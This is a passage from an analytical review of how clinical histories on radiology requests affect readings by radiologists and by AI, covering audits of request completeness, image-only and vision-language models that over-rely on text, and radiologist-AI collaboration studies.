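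Davies, George and colleagues (2018) checked one week of imaging requests in Bristol for *It's all in the history*, covering 1,548 requests for adult inpatients and emergency patients. Of these, 76% included a specific clinical question. Among requests that needed to say where the problem was, 74% did so. When the patient had relevant past illnesses or operations on record, only 49% of requests mentioned them.

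Requests for X-rays included the relevant past history 42% of the time, compared with 67% for CT, MRI and ultrasound. Emergency doctors gave the location more often than ward doctors (81% against 62%) but gave the past history less often (40% against 53%). The missing locations are a particular concern because knowing where a patient hurts most clearly helped radiologists to find small fractures.

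Imaging requests at other hospitals are also often incomplete. *Assessment of Reason for Exam Imaging Reporting and Data System (RI-RADS)* graded inpatient requests for completeness and put 92% of them in the three lowest of five grades. Requests for routine checks, such as the position of a tube, were especially likely to be incomplete, perhaps because doctors thought the purpose was obvious. In *Can radiology requisition quality reflect clinical reasoning?*, 97% of emergency CT requests included the doctor's impression of what was wrong, but only 29% included a clear diagnostic question.

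Some information also gets lost on the way to the radiologist. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* compared doctors' original orders with the version in the radiology department's computer system. The two matched exactly in 60% of cases, and in 81% after the hospital tried to fix the problem.

Radiologists notice these gaps but disagree about how much they matter. In the survey by Thormahlen and colleagues, 17 of 25 radiologists were dissatisfied with the histories they received, and none were satisfied. Yet ten said they could write a good report regardless of the history, and ten said they could not.

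### Why poor histories may not seem to cause errors

A teleradiology company tried to show its clients that poor histories lead to mistakes. Ridley reports in *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads* that the company's researchers reviewed more than 800 emergency cases that clients had sent back for a quality check. To their surprise, inadequate histories were not associated with more errors or more serious ones. Cases with errors were more likely to have a detailed history.

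The researchers attribute this to doctors writing more about complicated patients, whose images are also harder to read. Suppose simple cases come with a short history and radiologists make errors in 5% of them, while complicated cases come with a detailed history and radiologists make errors in 15%. Without the detailed history, they would have made errors in 20% of the complicated cases. The detailed history prevents a quarter of those errors, yet a simple comparison shows an error rate three times as high when the history is detailed.

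This explanation is plausible, but the study can't confirm it. Anjali Agrawal, who led the work, also suggested that experienced emergency radiologists may not need much history. That would fit the small benefit in the main experiment and the smaller gains among senior readers in some of the older studies.

*CheXthought* (2026), a large collection of chest X-ray readings with the readers' written reasoning, reduces the problem by comparing readings of the same image. For 25,666 images, at least one reader referred to the clinical context and at least one did not. Those who referred to it were on average only 1.4 percentage points more accurate. Readers chose whether to mention the context, so better readers may simply have mentioned it more often. The benefit was largest for findings often named or strongly implied in the request, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure.

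AI might improve the histories themselves. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* describes a study in which radiology readers compared histories written by language models with those from the referring doctors. The readers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet's histories the top rating for factual accuracy 68% of the time, and the doctors' histories 50% of the time. They also ranked Claude's first most often for usefulness in interpreting the scan. These ratings are opinions about the histories, and showing that patients benefit would require comparing diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework*, Rajpurkar and Topol consider having AI prepare the clinical context before the radiologist reads the image, but they think such systems need substantial improvement first.

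### What an image-only AI picks up about the history

An AI that can summarise the history can also use it to make its own prediction. One argument for keeping radiologists involved is that they have information about the patient that the AI lacks, but this advantage may already be smaller than it seems.

Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, trained a program to predict what a chest X-ray would show using only discharge summaries from the patient's earlier hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.75 for oedema, 0.71 for pneumothorax and 0.59 for pneumonia, so old notes contain useful information about some findings and very little about others.

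They then tested an image-only AI on patients whose notes suggested different levels of risk. For oedema, its AUC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. The AI was worse at distinguishing patients with oedema from those without it when the notes gave doctors more reason to suspect it.

The researchers also paired each patient who had a finding with one who did not but whose notes suggested the same risk. The image-only AI did worse on these pairs for every finding. Its AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.72 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for fluid around the lung.

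One explanation is that the AI infers some of the history from the image. For example, a chest drain shows that doctors are already treating a pneumothorax. Another explanation is that high-risk patients without the finding have other abnormalities that make their X-rays harder to read. Wang and colleagues can't tell which is right. If the AI does infer history from the image, a radiologist who adds the history to an image-only AI prediction will count part of the history twice.

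### Giving the history to the AI

Vision-language models take images and text as input and produce text. Some already receive much of the information a radiologist would. The report-drafting model that Huang (2025) describes takes the X-ray and a text prompt with clinical information. The prompt also lists the patient's most recent X-ray of the same body part, if there is one, and how long ago it was taken.

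Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested eight such models on 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The models had to classify each X-ray as normal or abnormal. The researchers gave them the X-ray, the accompanying text or both, and sometimes replaced either the X-ray or the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The table shows the accuracy of the two strongest models.

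| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 67% | 68% |
| Text only | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray and matching text | 83% | 83% |
| X-ray and misleading text | 18% | 17% |

The models were about 15 percentage points more accurate with both the X-ray and the text than with the X-ray alone, but no more accurate than with the text alone. When the text was misleading, they followed it and got most cases wrong. Telling them to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, did better with the text alone (81%) than with both (76%).

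The 15-point gain probably overstates what a clinical history would add. The paper calls the text given to the models a clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others, and the correct answers also came from radiology reports. If some of the text described what a radiologist had seen on the X-ray, the models could have copied the answer.

The models were also not obviously wrong to prefer the text. If the text points to the right answer 83% of the time and the model's own reading of the image is right 67% of the time, the odds of being right are about 4.9 to 1 for the text and 2 to 1 for the image reading. A model that knew only these two figures should follow the text whenever the two conflict, and its accuracy would be 83% with or without the image. The more basic problem is that these models read X-rays poorly. A model could still exceed 83% by following the image when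 it shows something unmistakable, but these models rarely did so.

Irrelevant text did less damage to the strongest models. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier examinations, such as a brain MRI or a knee X-ray. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, a smaller open model, fell from 79% to 66%. However, not all of the added text was irrelevant, because one of the invented reports was an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one.

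*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) found a related weakness in models given much less text. The models answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding. One model answered yes whatever the image, and another changed its answers when the image changed, but not toward the correct answer. Four others used the image, but they still gave about half of their originally correct answers after the researchers swapped it for one with the opposite answer. A medical model given only the question was right 55% of the time, more often than two of the models that were also given the X-ray.

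A high score on X-rays with text therefore doesn't show that a model can give a radiologist an independent opinion of the image. A false history can mislead radiologists too, but in the experiments that tested this, they did not ignore the image to this extent.

### Radiologists working with newer models

Experiments with newer AI have had mixed results, and most don't show whether the AI used the history. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025), 11 radiologists assessed brain tumours with and without a model's help, and the model made its own assessments with and without the radiologists' help. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

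| | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 |
| Radiologist with the model's help | 0.743 |
| Model alone | 0.824 |
| Model with a radiologist's help | 0.841 |

Unlike in the main experiment, AI assistance improved the radiologists' average performance here, and eight of the 11 did better with it. But they would have done even better by copying the model, as would most of the radiologists in the main experiment. Giving the radiologist's opinion to the model, which resembles statistical pooling, produced the best result, though it was only slightly better than the model alone.

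*A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) is more encouraging for AI assistance. Six radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and the researchers scored their answers with a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms in each category. The AI alone scored 52.9%. With its help, senior radiologists improved from 51.1% to 55.0% and mid-level radiologists from 46.1% to 56.4%, so both groups beat the AI. Senior radiologists also took less than half as long with the AI's help. Mid-level radiologists unexpectedly ended up ahead of senior ones, but with only six readers this could easily be chance.

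AI can also help by drafting the report. In a prospective study, *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists either edited chest X-ray reports drafted by a vision-language model or wrote their own. Experts gave the edited reports an average quality score of 4.37, compared with 4.11 for the others. The reports were part of real clinical work, and a senior radiologist checked each one before the hospital issued it. But the quality scores may reflect clear and complete writing as well as correct diagnosis.

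The most direct evidence on the radiologist's advantage comes from *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on an experiment in which radiologists again read chest X-rays with and without clinical history and AI predictions. It concludes that seeing AI predictions makes radiologists benefit less from the history. Without AI, the history helped most in the cases where it was most informative, but with AI, radiologists ended up further from the fully informed answer in those same cases. They also paid less attention to the history and stayed closer to the AI prediction.

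Some loss is reasonable, because a radiologist who has learned more from the image needs the history less. But the researchers estimate that the loss was about 2.6 times what Bayes' rule justifies. Agarwal and colleagues found no interaction between history and AI predictions on average, but their estimate was imprecise, and an average can hide a loss in the cases where the history matters most. If the finding of excess loss holds up, radiologists may already be giving up some of their advantage over an AI that hasn't seen the history.

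### More overlap between the two sources

An AI that also reads the history will have more evidence in common with the radiologist. None of these experiments compared how radiologists use an AI that has the history with how they use one that doesn't, so the effects can only be inferred.

Signal dependence neglect could cause larger errors when the AI also reads the history. Suppose 15% of patients have pneumonia, and one patient's history has a likelihood ratio of 3 and their X-ray a likelihood ratio of 4. A radiologist who uses both correctly reaches a probability of 68%. Suppose the AI has drawn the same conclusions from the same evidence. Its prediction adds no information, so the probability should stay at 68%. The table shows what happens if the radiologist treats the prediction as independent evidence.

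| | AI has only the image | AI has the image and the history |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 68% | 68% |
| Ignoring the overlap, with full weight on both sources | 89% | 96% |
| Ignoring the overlap, with the weights from the main experiment | 74% | 79% |

The radiologist double-counts the image in the first column, and both the image and the history in the second. Giving the AI little weight limits the resulting error, as it did with the image-only AI. In practice, an AI would not draw exactly the same conclusions as the radiologist, so its prediction would usually add some information. The weights might also change if radiologists knew the AI had read the history.

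A false history in the request would also become more dangerous if the AI read it, because it could lead the radiologist and the AI to the same error. An image-only AI's prediction may still differ from a misled radiologist's reading, which gives the radiologist a reason to look again. The results with misleading text suggest that shared errors are a serious risk with current vision-language models.

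If the AI also reads the clinical history, its information overlaps more with the radiologist's. Statistical pooling could account for this, but a hospital would have to refit the formula, because the old weights were fitted when the radiologist's reading added information from the history that the AI lacked. The radiologist's reading would probably deserve less weight in the new formula, unless the radiologist had also looked at earlier images or spoken to the treating doctor.

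A hospital could instead give the AI only the image and leave the history to the radiologist, which would make the AI's prediction a more independent second opinion. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the AI might still infer some of the history from the image. The hospital would also give up any accuracy the AI could gain from the history, which might matter more than the added independence.
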